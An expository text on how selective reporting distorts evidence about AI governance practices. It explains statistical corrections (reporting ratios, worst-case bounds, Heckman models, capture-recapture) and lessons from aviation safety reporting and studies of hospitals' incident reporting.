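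Workshops may help with laboratory research, but companies hold much of the evidence about AI in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas where AI is used, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to investigate or publicise problems with their products. The count fits that explanation, but it doesn't show whether companies suppressed such research or never did it. The low figure for universities suggests that poor access to data also contributes.

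Lee argues on economic grounds that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding a record of someone else's failure took longer than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search huge numbers of these records quickly, so Lee considers the records worth publishing. The argument is plausible for readers but weaker for writers. The experiments that Franco and colleagues followed went unpublished mostly because nobody wrote them up, and better search does not reward anyone for doing so. Lee acknowledges that the paper does not solve this incentive problem.

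Chauhan worries about what happens if null results stay unpublished while AI systems take over more research. Psychology papers report support for about 92% of their hypotheses, but only about 36% of findings held up when other researchers repeated a sample of 100 studies. Chauhan calls this difference of 56 percentage points the "null result gap". An AI system that searches the literature, summarises it and then evaluates its own summary could favour positive findings at every step. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and concludes that together they would more than double the distortion.

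That figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the multipliers in a working system, and any three numbers above 1 would produce some amplification. The 56-point gap is also rough, because a failed replication does not prove the original finding was false. But the concern about searching also applies to policy guidance, because the language models behind the OECD's Toolkit score documents for their relevance to a policy measure. A glowing account of human sign-off and a careful null result would be equally relevant, but the models can score the null result only if someone has written it up.

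Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than none, and proposes sorting failures into those where the method was flawed, those where a sound test found no effect, and ambiguous cases where nobody can tell which happened. The ministry's finding that sign-off made no difference to its shortlists could fall into any of these categories. If it compared only a dozen vacancies, the test was too small to detect much. If it compared thousands and its officers read every file carefully, other ministries should take the result seriously. If nobody recorded whether the officers read the files, the ministry cannot tell whether careful review failed or never took place.

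## Estimating how far selected reports overstate success

Suppose human sign-off makes hiring fairer at 300 of the 1,000 ministries that try it. Ministries where it worked have a 40% chance of publishing a case study, and those where it didn't have a 5% chance. This produces 120 published successes and 35 published failures, so 77% of the published cases are successes when the true rate is 30%. Estimating the true rate requires information that the published cases do not contain, and the available methods differ mainly in which additional information they need.

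### The reporting ratio

The size of the distortion depends on the reporting ratio, which is the probability that an organisation reports a success divided by the probability that it reports a failure. In the example it is 40/5, or 8. If odds are the number of successes for each failure, the odds among published cases equal the true odds multiplied by the reporting ratio:

published odds = true odds × reporting ratio

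The true odds are 300/700, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 8 gives 3.43 successes for each failure, which is the same as 77%.

| Reporting ratio | Published success rate if 10% succeed | If 30% succeed | If 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 18% | 46% | 75% |
| 4 | 31% | 63% | 86% |
| 8 | 47% | 77% | 92% |
| 30 | 77% | 93% | 98% |

The total amount of reporting doesn't affect the share of successes in the collection, as long as the ratio between the publication rates for successes and failures stays the same. If ministries published only 4% of successes and 0.5% of failures, the collection would be a tenth of the size, but 77% of its cases would still be successes. Ratios from successive stages multiply. If ministries are four times as likely to submit a success as a failure, and collectors are twice as likely to feature a submitted success as a submitted failure,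 then a success is eight times as likely as a failure to be featured.

Dividing the published odds of success by the ratio gives the true odds. A collection of 24 successes and one failure has published odds of 24. If the ratio is 8, the true odds are 3 and the practice succeeds 75% of the time. If the ratio is 24, the practice succeeds only half the time. A reader who doesn't know the ratio can ask whether successes could plausibly be 24 times as likely to appear as failures. *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) recommends this approach for meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, because most contain too few studies to estimate the ratio reliably.

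Mathur and VanderWeele estimated these ratios for 58 meta-analyses to show which values are plausible. On average, significant positive results were 1.17 times as likely to be published as other results, and they estimated that the true ratio exceeds about 3.5 in only one meta-analysis in twenty. The average was 4.7 in Metalab, an online collection of meta-analyses on child development. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, found much stronger selection in experimental economics and psychology, where significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published.

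Mathur and VanderWeele had also expected higher ratios. They tentatively suggest that the ratios were low because meta-analysts look for results that papers mention only in passing and write to researchers for missing figures. Someone collecting AI cases might lower the ratio in the same way by telephoning ministries. The low average may also be partly due to the inclusion rules, which required at least 40 studies and at least three results of each kind, and so would have excluded a collection with 24 successes and one failure.

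Nobody has measured the ratio for AI governance cases. If it lies between 1.17 and 30, the true success rate behind those 25 cases is between 95% and 44%. To narrow that range, a collector would need a set of attempts whose outcomes it knows whether or not they were published. For example, a government with a complete register could pick 200 finished projects at random, ask how each turned out, and check which ones appear in the collection. If it found 24 of the 60 successes there and 7 of the 140 failures, the ratio would be 8. If a collector can't do this but has reason to think the ratio is stable, it can still follow trends, because the published odds of success will then change in proportion to the true odds.

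### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing cases

A collector that knows how many organisations tried a practice can work out the highest and lowest success rates that fit the reports, without any estimate of the ratio. Suppose 400 AI deployers have introduced sign-off, 25 of them report on it, and 24 of those claim success. The overall success rate is an average of the rate among deployers that reported and the rate among those that did not, weighted by the size of each group:

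true rate = (share reporting × success rate of those reporting) + (share silent × success rate of those silent)

The reports contain no information about the last figure. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 6% (24 of 400), if all 375 silent deployers failed, to 99.75% (399 of 400), if they all succeeded. Even the 6% depends on the 24 claims being true.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes that a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it also contains more missing answers. The width of the bounds equals the share of deployers that did not report, which is 93.75 percentage points here. If 40,000 deployers had tried sign-off and 2,500 had reported, 2,400 of them claiming success, the bounds would be just as wide.

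The statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski argues that narrowing the bounds requires assumptions, and that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible.

The bounds at least show how much each assumption narrows the range. If silent deployers did no better than those that reported, the upper limit falls to 96%. If the reporting ratio is also no higher than 30, the lower limit rises to 44%. To conclude that the success rate is 96%, a reader would have to assume that whether deployers report is unrelated to their results. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Even the mildest assumption, that silent deployers did no better, could fail for review boards, because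 their best decisions may leave nothing to report.

A small follow-up survey is more useful than any of these assumptions. For example, the collector might pick 40 of the 375 silent deployers at random and phone them until 36 answer, of whom 9 had succeeded. The estimated success rate among silent deployers would then be between 22.5%, if the other four all failed, and 32.5%, if they all succeeded. This puts the rate for all 400 deployers between 27% and 36%. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to roughly 16% to 49%, which still rules out a rate close to 96%.

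Persistently seeking replies matters more than contacting many deployers. If the collector e-mailed 200 silent deployers and only 50 replied, the bounds would still be about 70 points wide, because the outcomes for three-quarters of the sample would be unknown.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) demonstrates this in an experiment. Participants read an article that described voters as sharply divided or largely in agreement, and ten days later rated how polarised voters were on a scale from 0 to 6. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not complete the second survey, so the article's effect could have been anywhere from −1.54 to 1.71 points. The researchers then chose 100 of the missing participants at random and offered them $4 instead of $1. Seventy-two answered, which narrowed the range to between −0.34 and 0.57.

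To use this method, a collector of AI cases needs a list of every organisation that tried the practice, a definition of success that it can apply in a telephone call, and enough staff time to pursue a few dozen organisations. It may also have to promise confidentiality, since a ministry that was worried about publicity the first time probably still is.

### Modelling the decision to report

In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a correction that estimates the link between reporting and results. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes the model, which has one equation for results and another for whether an organisation reports. Each equation combines known characteristics, such as size, with an unexplained part. If the unexplained factors that make an organisation more successful also make it more likely to report, the two unexplained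 parts are positively correlated, and published results will overstate how well organisations do overall.

The average result among organisations that report equals the average one would expect from their known characteristics, plus a correction for selection:

average reported result = expected result + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two unexplained parts, and σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the results. The term λ grows as reporting becomes rarer. If the unexplained parts follow bell curves, λ is 0.80 when half of the organisations report and 1.97 when 25 of 400 do.

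Suppose those 25 ministries are otherwise typical, they report that complaints fell by 12 percentage points on average, and σ is 10 points. With a correlation of 0.3, selection accounts for about 6 of the 12 points. With a correlation of 0.6, it accounts for nearly all of them. With a correlation of 0.9, complaints would have risen by an average of almost 6 points across all 400 ministries.

Heckman's procedure estimates the correction in two steps. The first uses data on all the organisations, including those that did not report, to calculate each one's probability of reporting, and from this its λ. The second tests whether organisations with a higher λ have better results than their characteristics would predict. To do this reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether an organisation reports but has no effect on its results.

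People who refuse an HIV test may be more or less likely to have the virus than those who agree. Surveys can sometimes correct for this with a variable that affects who agrees to a test but is unrelated to who has the virus. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* describes models that use the interviewer's identity, since some interviewers persuade more people than others but a person's interviewer should have no connection with whether that person has HIV. If two interviewers visit similar households and the more persuasive one finds a higher infection rate, people who are harder to persuade are probably more likely to have the virus.

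An equivalent for AI governance is hard to think of. A ministry with more staff has more time to fill in the OECD's form, but also more time to check the AI's recommendations. A minister's enthusiasm could affect both the project and the publicity. The OECD official who asks for cases might resemble the interviewer, but officials usually work with particular countries, which differ in how well they govern AI.

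Economists often cannot find such a variable either, according to *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025), and Heckman's estimates can be poor without one. Without such a variable, λ depends on the same characteristics as the results, so the analyst must rely on the assumed shape of the curves to separate selection from a real effect. The 2025 paper proposes a model that does not need the variable if the data include at least one continuous characteristic, but 25 short narratives would provide very little data for it. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, estimate bounds instead of a single value, and their model makes the bounds narrower than earlier ones. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021), in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*, provide software that fixes ρ at a chosen value so that analysts can see how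 the results would change, much as the example did with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

A collector can also create the missing variable. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) mentions researchers who randomly varied how intensively they followed up participants in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. A collector of AI cases could offer a random half of the 400 deployers a professional writer for their case studies. The offer cannot affect the projects' outcomes if the collector makes it after they have finished.

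Suppose 200 deployers receive no offer, and 12 of them report, 11 with a success. Another 200 receive the offer, and 60 of them report, 33 with a success. Because the collector formed the groups at random, their true success rates should be about the same. The published rates are 92% and 55%, so the first must be heavily selected. If the offer never discouraged reporting, it brought in about 48 extra deployers, about 22 of which (46%) had succeeded. The other 140 deployers that received the offer did not report, and may have done worse.

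Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues tested this idea in *Selection in Surveys*, using a survey about working conditions and jobs alongside government records on the whole population. People who answered differed greatly from those who did not, even after adjustment for known characteristics. Random differences in payment revealed this bias without the records. But existing correction methods gave estimates that were either very imprecise or far from the truth, partly because higher payments and reminder e-mails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. A model that allowed for these opposing effects came closer to the truth.

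Their finding is also a reason for caution about cheaper corrections that rely on follow-up without randomisation, such as the one in *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024). Suppose the success rate is 96% among deployers that answer the first invitation, 80% among those that need one reminder and 65% among those that need two. The trend might run the other way if the collector had offered money or writing help instead of reminders, so the collector can't safely extend it to conclude that deployers that never answer did worse still.

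To use Heckman's model, a collector would need basic facts about every deployer, including those that don't report, and numerical results from those that do. It would also need to plan the random offer before inviting any cases.

### Corrections for publication bias

People who review scientific research can sometimes estimate the reporting ratio from published results. Andrews and Kasy describe two ways to do this.

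One method relies on replications, in which researchers repeat published experiments with new participants. Suppose that among all experiments, published or not, there are 200 where the original finds a significant effect and an identical replication would not, and 200 where the reverse is true. The numbers should match because chance affects originals and replications in the same way. If journals publish every original with a significant result but only a tenth of the others, replicators will find 200 experiments of the first type and 20 of the second. Dividing 200 by 20 gives a reporting ratio of 10, meaning that significant results are ten times as likely to be published.

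The other method compares small studies with large ones. If published small pilots report much larger improvements than published large ones, small pilots with weaker results are probably missing, as seems to have happened with nudge trials in journals. This assumes that the true effect does not depend on the size of the study. The comparison would mislead if small offices really got better results because they trained their officers more carefully.

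These methods estimate how much more likely some results are to be published than others, but not how many studies are missing, because halving every study's chance of publication would leave the pattern of results the same. Andrews and Kasy found that studies showing that minimum wages significantly reduce employment were about three times as likely to be published as those without a significant result. The methods can also detect selection in an unexpected direction. In research on whether deworming helps children gain weight, null results seemed more likely to be published than significant ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection.

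AI case studies rarely include the figures needed for such calculations. For example, without a standard error for the Korean procurement assistant's 70% time saving, readers cannot tell whether it came from a small pilot that did well by chance or a large, reliable one.

A ministry can often supply the four counts needed to calculate a missing standard error. If it received 120 complaints from 3,000 applicants before sign-off and 90 from another 3,000 afterwards, the complaint rate fell from 4% to 3%. The standard error of this difference is about 0.47 points, so the fall is 2.1 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Collectors could ask for the counts behind each percentage, although a before-and-after difference still would not show that sign-off caused the fall.

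Better figures would not be enough if the practice's effects vary widely from place to place. Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2019), in *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, explain that the methods perform poorly then. In the psychology meta-analyses they examined, only 3.8% of the groups of studies had results similar enough to use. The effects of human sign-off may differ at least as much between a tax office and a hospital ward.

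The collection also has to include some results that were not successes. Mathur and VanderWeele correct for selection by giving these results more weight. If such a result is an eighth as likely to appear as a success, it counts eight times. For the most extreme selection, they analyse these results alone. In 75 studies of violent video games and aggression, this reduced the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.08, so publication bias of the kind they modelled could not explain the whole link. That conclusion rested on 27 studies whose results were not significantly positive.

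With 24 published successes and one failure, the correction would depend on a single case. At a reporting ratio of 8, the estimated success rate is 75%, but it would be 59% if two of the 25 cases had been failures and 100% if none had been. To use these methods well, a collector would probably need at least 40 evaluations of the same practice, all with effect sizes and standard errors and some with null results. Mathur and VanderWeele set 40 as the minimum for their own estimates.

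### Counting failures that appear on no list

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked. Collectors can estimate the total number of failed AI deployments in a similar way by comparing two lists of failures. Suppose a list based on news reports has 40 failures, a list based on government audits has 30, and 10 failures appear on both. The news list includes a third of the failures that auditors found. If it also includes a third of all failures, the total is 120.

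This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. According to *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023), the standard correction comes from work that Chapman published in 1951. It adds one to each of the three counts, multiplies the totals for the two lists, divides by the overlap, and subtracts one:

(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 115

The lists contain 60 different failures, so about 55 appear on neither. The usual formula gives a standard error of 23, so a 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to 160.

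That interval allows for chance but not for dependence between the lists, which can cause a much larger error. Suppose there are really 200 failures. Twenty are notorious, and each list has a 60% chance of including any one of them. For the other 180, the chance is about 16% for the news list and 10% for the audit list. On average, the lists have 40 and 30 entries and share 10, as before, so Chapman's formula again gives 115. The notorious cases increase the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

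This happens even if the people who compile the lists never speak to each other. But *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that the bias disappears if only one list favours some cases over others. If the auditors chose deployments at random, so that they were equally likely to find any failure, the news list could concentrate on famous failures without distorting the estimated total.

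Two lists based on news reports would be a poor choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that AI incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations, so two of them are likely to miss the same obscure failures. An estimate from such lists is safer to read as a minimum. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) takes a similar view of its own estimate, which is based on two computer searches that probably missed the same items.

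People can also pass cases from one list to another. In Norway, a doctor may be more likely to record a death as work-related if the police and the labour inspectorate already know about it, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. This dependence increases the overlap between lists and makes the estimated total too low. A third list can help researchers estimate some of the dependence, but *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed that the usual models can still be seriously wrong when one source refers cases to another.

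Dependence can also make the estimated total too large. Suppose one list comes from lawsuits and the other from voluntary admissions. A ministry being sued will probably stop making admissions, so few failures will appear on both lists. If the lists shared three cases instead of ten, the estimate would rise from 115 to about 317.

Matching errors have the same effect. If a collector failed to recognise five of the ten shared cases because the lists described them differently, the estimate would be 211. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that two of the best-known incident databases define incidents slightly differently and sometimes combine several events in one entry. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example of a misleading estimate from a computer-checked mathematical proof known to have 74,660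 links between files. A simple matching method that produced false matches gave a 95% interval of 90,654 to 91,930.

A collector therefore needs two lists that cover the same period and use the same definition of failure, with enough detail about the organisation, system and date to match entries. At least one list should preferably come from a random audit. To convert the estimated number of failures into a failure rate, the collector would also need the total number of deployments. Even then, it would not know which organisations had the 55 missing failures or what went wrong in them.

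## What voluntary reporting in aviation and hospitals has shown

Anyone collecting accounts of failures usually has to ask someone who was there what went wrong, and that person may have made the mistake. Aviation and medicine have worked on this problem for decades. Both have voluntary safety schemes through which people or organisations can report errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), usually with some protection from punishment. Researchers in both fields have also counted events without relying on voluntary reports, which gives some idea of what those reports leave out.

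### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, misread the approach chart and came down too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia and everyone on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost done the same thing at the same place during a night approach, and had realised it only after landing. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the pilots reported the incident to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. But there was no system for passing such warnings to other airlines.

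The United pilots admitted their mistake and their employer acted on it, but no one outside the company was warned. Similarly, if a ministry describes a failed AI project only in an internal memo, other ministries can't learn from it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in May 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their right to fly, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it wanted the data for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA ran it, and the FAA paid most of the cost. A committee of representatives from across the industry helped design the scheme and recommended it to their unions and members. NASA credits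 the committee with much of the scheme's acceptance.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and climbs 1,000 feet higher than the controller allowed. The pilot fills in a form online or posts a paper copy. The top part of the form, called the identification strip, carries the pilot's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what follows:

1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time it arrived.
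2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it, leaving out anything that would identify the pilot.
4. They combine reports about the same event into one record, and choose some reports for detailed analysis. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up anything that is missing or ambiguous.
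5. NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot and deletes the name, address and date stamp from its own files.
6. After a final check, the coded account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

The returned strip gives pilots the proof of filing they need for protection, so NASA doesn't have to keep a list of everyone who filed a report. NASA could not promise confidentiality if it had such a list to hand over.

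Pilots get two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA might still learn of the mistake from somebody else, such as the controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
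- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. According to the FAA, reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

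The waiver gives people a personal reason to report their own mistakes, which the ministries in earlier examples did not have. It probably also affects which mistakes they report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the extra 1,000 feet has more to gain from filing than one whose error nobody saw. Some reports will therefore describe events that the FAA could have discovered anyway, although radar would not have shown why the pilot made the error.

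### Two million reports and no rates

In its early days, the scheme received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month. By April 2026, when the scheme turned 50, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

NASA warns that voluntary reports, even in large numbers, "cannot be considered a representative sample" of the events they describe, and adds that people sometimes treat them as one. The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. Ten thousand reports of altitude errors could mean that pilots made 20,000 errors and reported half, or that they made 100,000 and reported a tenth.

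Trends in the number of ASRS reports are also hard to interpret. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when airlines flew much less. As reports recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. NASA may well be right, but more flights or more dangerous flights would also have produced more reports, and the count alone is not enough to rule out either.

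A voluntary report can warn of a hazard without showing how common it is. In 2023, an ASRS alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop in which aircraft wait their turn, at one navigation beacon. The pilots' chart showed the pattern in a different direction from the controllers' chart. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by October. One accurate report would have been enough to reveal the problem, no matter how many pilots had noticed it without reporting it. After another alert that year, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that marked pavement closed to aircraft, because crews could miss it in bad weather.

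NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. It cannot order anyone to fix anything, and *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA does not verify the reports, so the recipient of an alert has to investigate. When NASA issued an alert questioning the procedures for moving aircraft around the airport at Charlotte, North Carolina, the airport concluded that a controller had given one crew the wrong instructions, and worked on the controllers' communication.

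Voluntary reports are also useful for learning why incidents happen. Radar could have shown that the United crew was too low on its approach to Dulles, but the pilots could explain what they had thought they were allowed to do. NASA considers this the main advantage of asking participants, and sees the reports as a complement to mandatory reports and automatic monitoring.

The reports can also establish a minimum number of incidents. If 40 crews report misreading the same chart, crews have misread it at least 40 times, provided the accounts are accurate and no two describe the same incident. That could be reason enough to redraw the chart. The reports would be much less useful for finding out whether the new chart worked. If only ten crews report a misreading the following year, the chart may be clearer, or crews may think the problem is already known and not worth reporting.

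### Telephoning pilots instead of waiting for them

NASA also tried to measure how often such events happen. In 1997, a White House commission called for a fivefold reduction in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years, but existing data could not track many of the less serious events that might precede an accident. In response, NASA created the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of a random sample of pilots. Interviewers asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown recently, usually in the previous 60 days, which supplied the denominator that ASRS lacks. They then asked how many times the pilot had experienced each of a long list of events, such as hitting a bird or abandoning a take-off.

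The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) reports 29,882 interviews between April 2001 and December 2004, 25,105 with airline pilots and the rest with general aviation pilots, a group that here included private, charter and commuter pilots. The council estimated completion rates of 85% for the airline survey, 70% for the general aviation survey and about 80% overall. NASA had no working telephone number for many of the pilots it selected. With those pilots included, the council put the response rates at 69% and 50%, which are still far higher than the share of AI deployers that answer a typical call for cases.

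The preliminary results showed more safety problems than other reporting systems did. In October 2007 Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, told a congressional committee that they implied "nearly four times" as many engine failures as the FAA had documented. SpaceNews reported that Griffin did not find this credible. The results also implied that airliners made four unscheduled landings a day because of unruly passengers. Griffin could recall two or three such landings since September 2001, and said that four a day would have been on the news every night.

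A survey could easily go wrong on an event this rare, as a rough calculation shows. About 7,000 airline pilots a year answered questions about 60 days each. If there were 80,000 airline pilots, each event a pilot mentioned would represent about 70 across the whole workforce in a year. Four landings a day is 1,460 a year, so 21 mistaken answers out of 7,000 would be enough to produce Griffin's figure. For example, a pilot might describe a real landing but place it in the wrong two months.

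Double counting can also inflate estimates of engine failures, because an airline flight has at least two pilots and either might be in the sample. Scaling up from pilots to flights without correcting for this will count each failure at least twice. The National Research Council found that the team knew about the problem but had not worked out how to correct for it.

The sample was also less random than it looked. To avoid telephoning hundreds of thousands of private pilots, the team limited the airline survey to people with certain certificates, including one for flight engineers. Modern airliners don't carry flight engineers, so the pilots who held this certificate tended to be older, more senior and in charge of larger aircraft. Wide-body aircraft made up 29% of the aircraft in the survey but 17% in government statistics, while small aircraft made up 6.5% in the survey but 19% in the statistics.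 Pilots could also remove themselves from the public list that NASA used. By 2008, 36% of those with a flight engineer's certificate had done so, compared with 6% of all pilots.

The National Research Council also complained that several questions defined events vaguely, and that others asked for facts a pilot would not know without an inspection after landing, such as the source of smoke. A substantial share of answers gave implausibly high numbers of hours, flights or events, which the interviewers' software could have flagged during the call. The council concluded that nobody should use the public data to calculate rates or trends.

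The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the project more favourably. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) called it "a successful proof of concept" and judged that the team had planned the airline survey according to accepted principles, including experiments on how well pilots remember events. GAO agreed that the sample and the records had serious limitations, but thought a new survey could overcome them. The two verdicts are compatible because GAO was mostly judging the method, while the council was judging how the released data could be used.

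The fourfold gap remains unexplained. The survey probably overcounted some events, and its results on unruly passengers are good evidence of that. But the official count of engine failures could also have been too low, since it included only documented failures. NASA could have investigated by comparing the survey with other records event by event. GAO found that nobody had fully analysed the data or checked them against other sources. NASA had convened groups of aviation experts to assess the results, but never gave them the raw data and disbanded them before they reached agreement.

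NASA was also slow to release the data. It turned down a request from the Associated Press, which had been asking for more than a year. Its main stated reason was the pilots' confidentiality, but it added in its letter that publication could affect public confidence in airlines and their "commercial welfare". Griffin told the committee that it had been a mistake to suggest this and that nobody had meant to hide anything. Robert Dodd, who had led the survey, agreed that there was nothing particularly alarming in the data. From December 2007 NASA released edited versions that grouped the answers by year to protect the pilots, so readers could not follow changes within a year.

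The FAA chose NASA to collect reports in the 1970s because NASA was independent of the regulator. This made it easier for pilots to trust NASA with their mistakes, but did not ensure that NASA would publish unwelcome totals. NAOMS was also expensive. According to SpaceNews, NASA spent $11.3 million on it, which works out at almost $380 per interview, including development.

### Checking hospital reports against patients' records

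Researchers can use hospitals' detailed records of each patient's care to count harm without relying on anyone's memory. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, has used these records to test how much harm hospitals' own systems detect. Fuel records allowed the same kind of test of electric utilities' claims about emissions.

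HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of possible harm, and other checks identified readmissions and diagnoses that were not present on arrival. This screening left 420 cases for doctors to examine. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, ranging from temporary problems that needed treatment to deaths. Not all of these events involved an error.

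The office then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event to an internal incident reporting system. It received answers about 293 events at 189 hospitals. All the hospitals had such a system, but staff had reported only 40 of the events, or 14%. They had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

The hospitals' administrators said that staff had not reported 62% of all events because they did not see them as something to report. Some of these events involved no obvious error, some involved harm that was a known side effect, and some involved harm so common that staff had become used to it. Another 25% of events were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed that a colleague would do it. If staff had reported all of these too, the reporting rate would have risen from 14% to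 38%.

These explanations came from administrators, not from the nurses and doctors who failed to report, and an administrator might prefer to blame confusion rather than fear. However, HHS OIG found no significant difference in reporting between the more serious events and the temporary ones, which supports the administrators' explanations. If staff had mainly been hiding harm to avoid blame, they would probably have hidden the serious events most often.

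Reporting varied much more by type of event. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Falls happen at an obvious moment, and hospitals often train staff to report them. In a hospital with ten falls and 100 catheter problems, these rates would produce ten reports of falls and about six of catheter problems. A manager who relied on the reports would wrongly prioritize falls. Some administrators told the office that incomplete reports might draw money towards events that are easy to notice.

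Record review also misses events, because reviewers can find only what someone wrote in the record. These reviewers were looking for harm, so their count would not include a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time. The true reporting rate could be higher than 14%, because hospitals might have failed to find some old reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

### Whether hospitals improved

In July 2025 HHS OIG published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a similar study of patients who left hospital in October 2018. It is the source of the widely quoted figure that hospitals missed 49% of harm events. Several news outlets compared this with the 86% from 2012 and described a large improvement. TechTarget, for example, interpreted the lower figure as a sign that hospitals had become better at reporting in *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

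The two percentages measure different things. In 2012 the office counted only events in incident reporting systems, while in 2025 it also counted events that hospitals had detected by any other kind of surveillance.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
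| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through systems that monitor patients in real time (40%). Neither method requires a nurse or doctor to choose to file a report. The increase from 14% to 35% could therefore have occurred without more voluntary reporting.

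The share of events that hospitals missed is also uncertain. It lies between 49% and 65%, because the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events. The office sent its questions in 2023, about five years after the events, whereas the gap in the earlier study was about two years. The longer delay may have made it harder for hospitals to answer. In its overview, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, the office says only that hospitals "may have improved" at capturing harm.

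The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 20% they found it hard to tell the harm from the patient's illness. Hospitals should have captured only 8% of the missed events under their own standards. Some hospitals required reports only when a patient died or suffered serious injury, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, so an event could count as harm in one hospital and not in another. Ranking hospitals by their own reports would favour those with the narrowest definitions of harm.

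### Reports that the law required

Hospitals did not always report events even when they were required to. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that the rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured to outside authorities. Hospitals had reported five of those 15.

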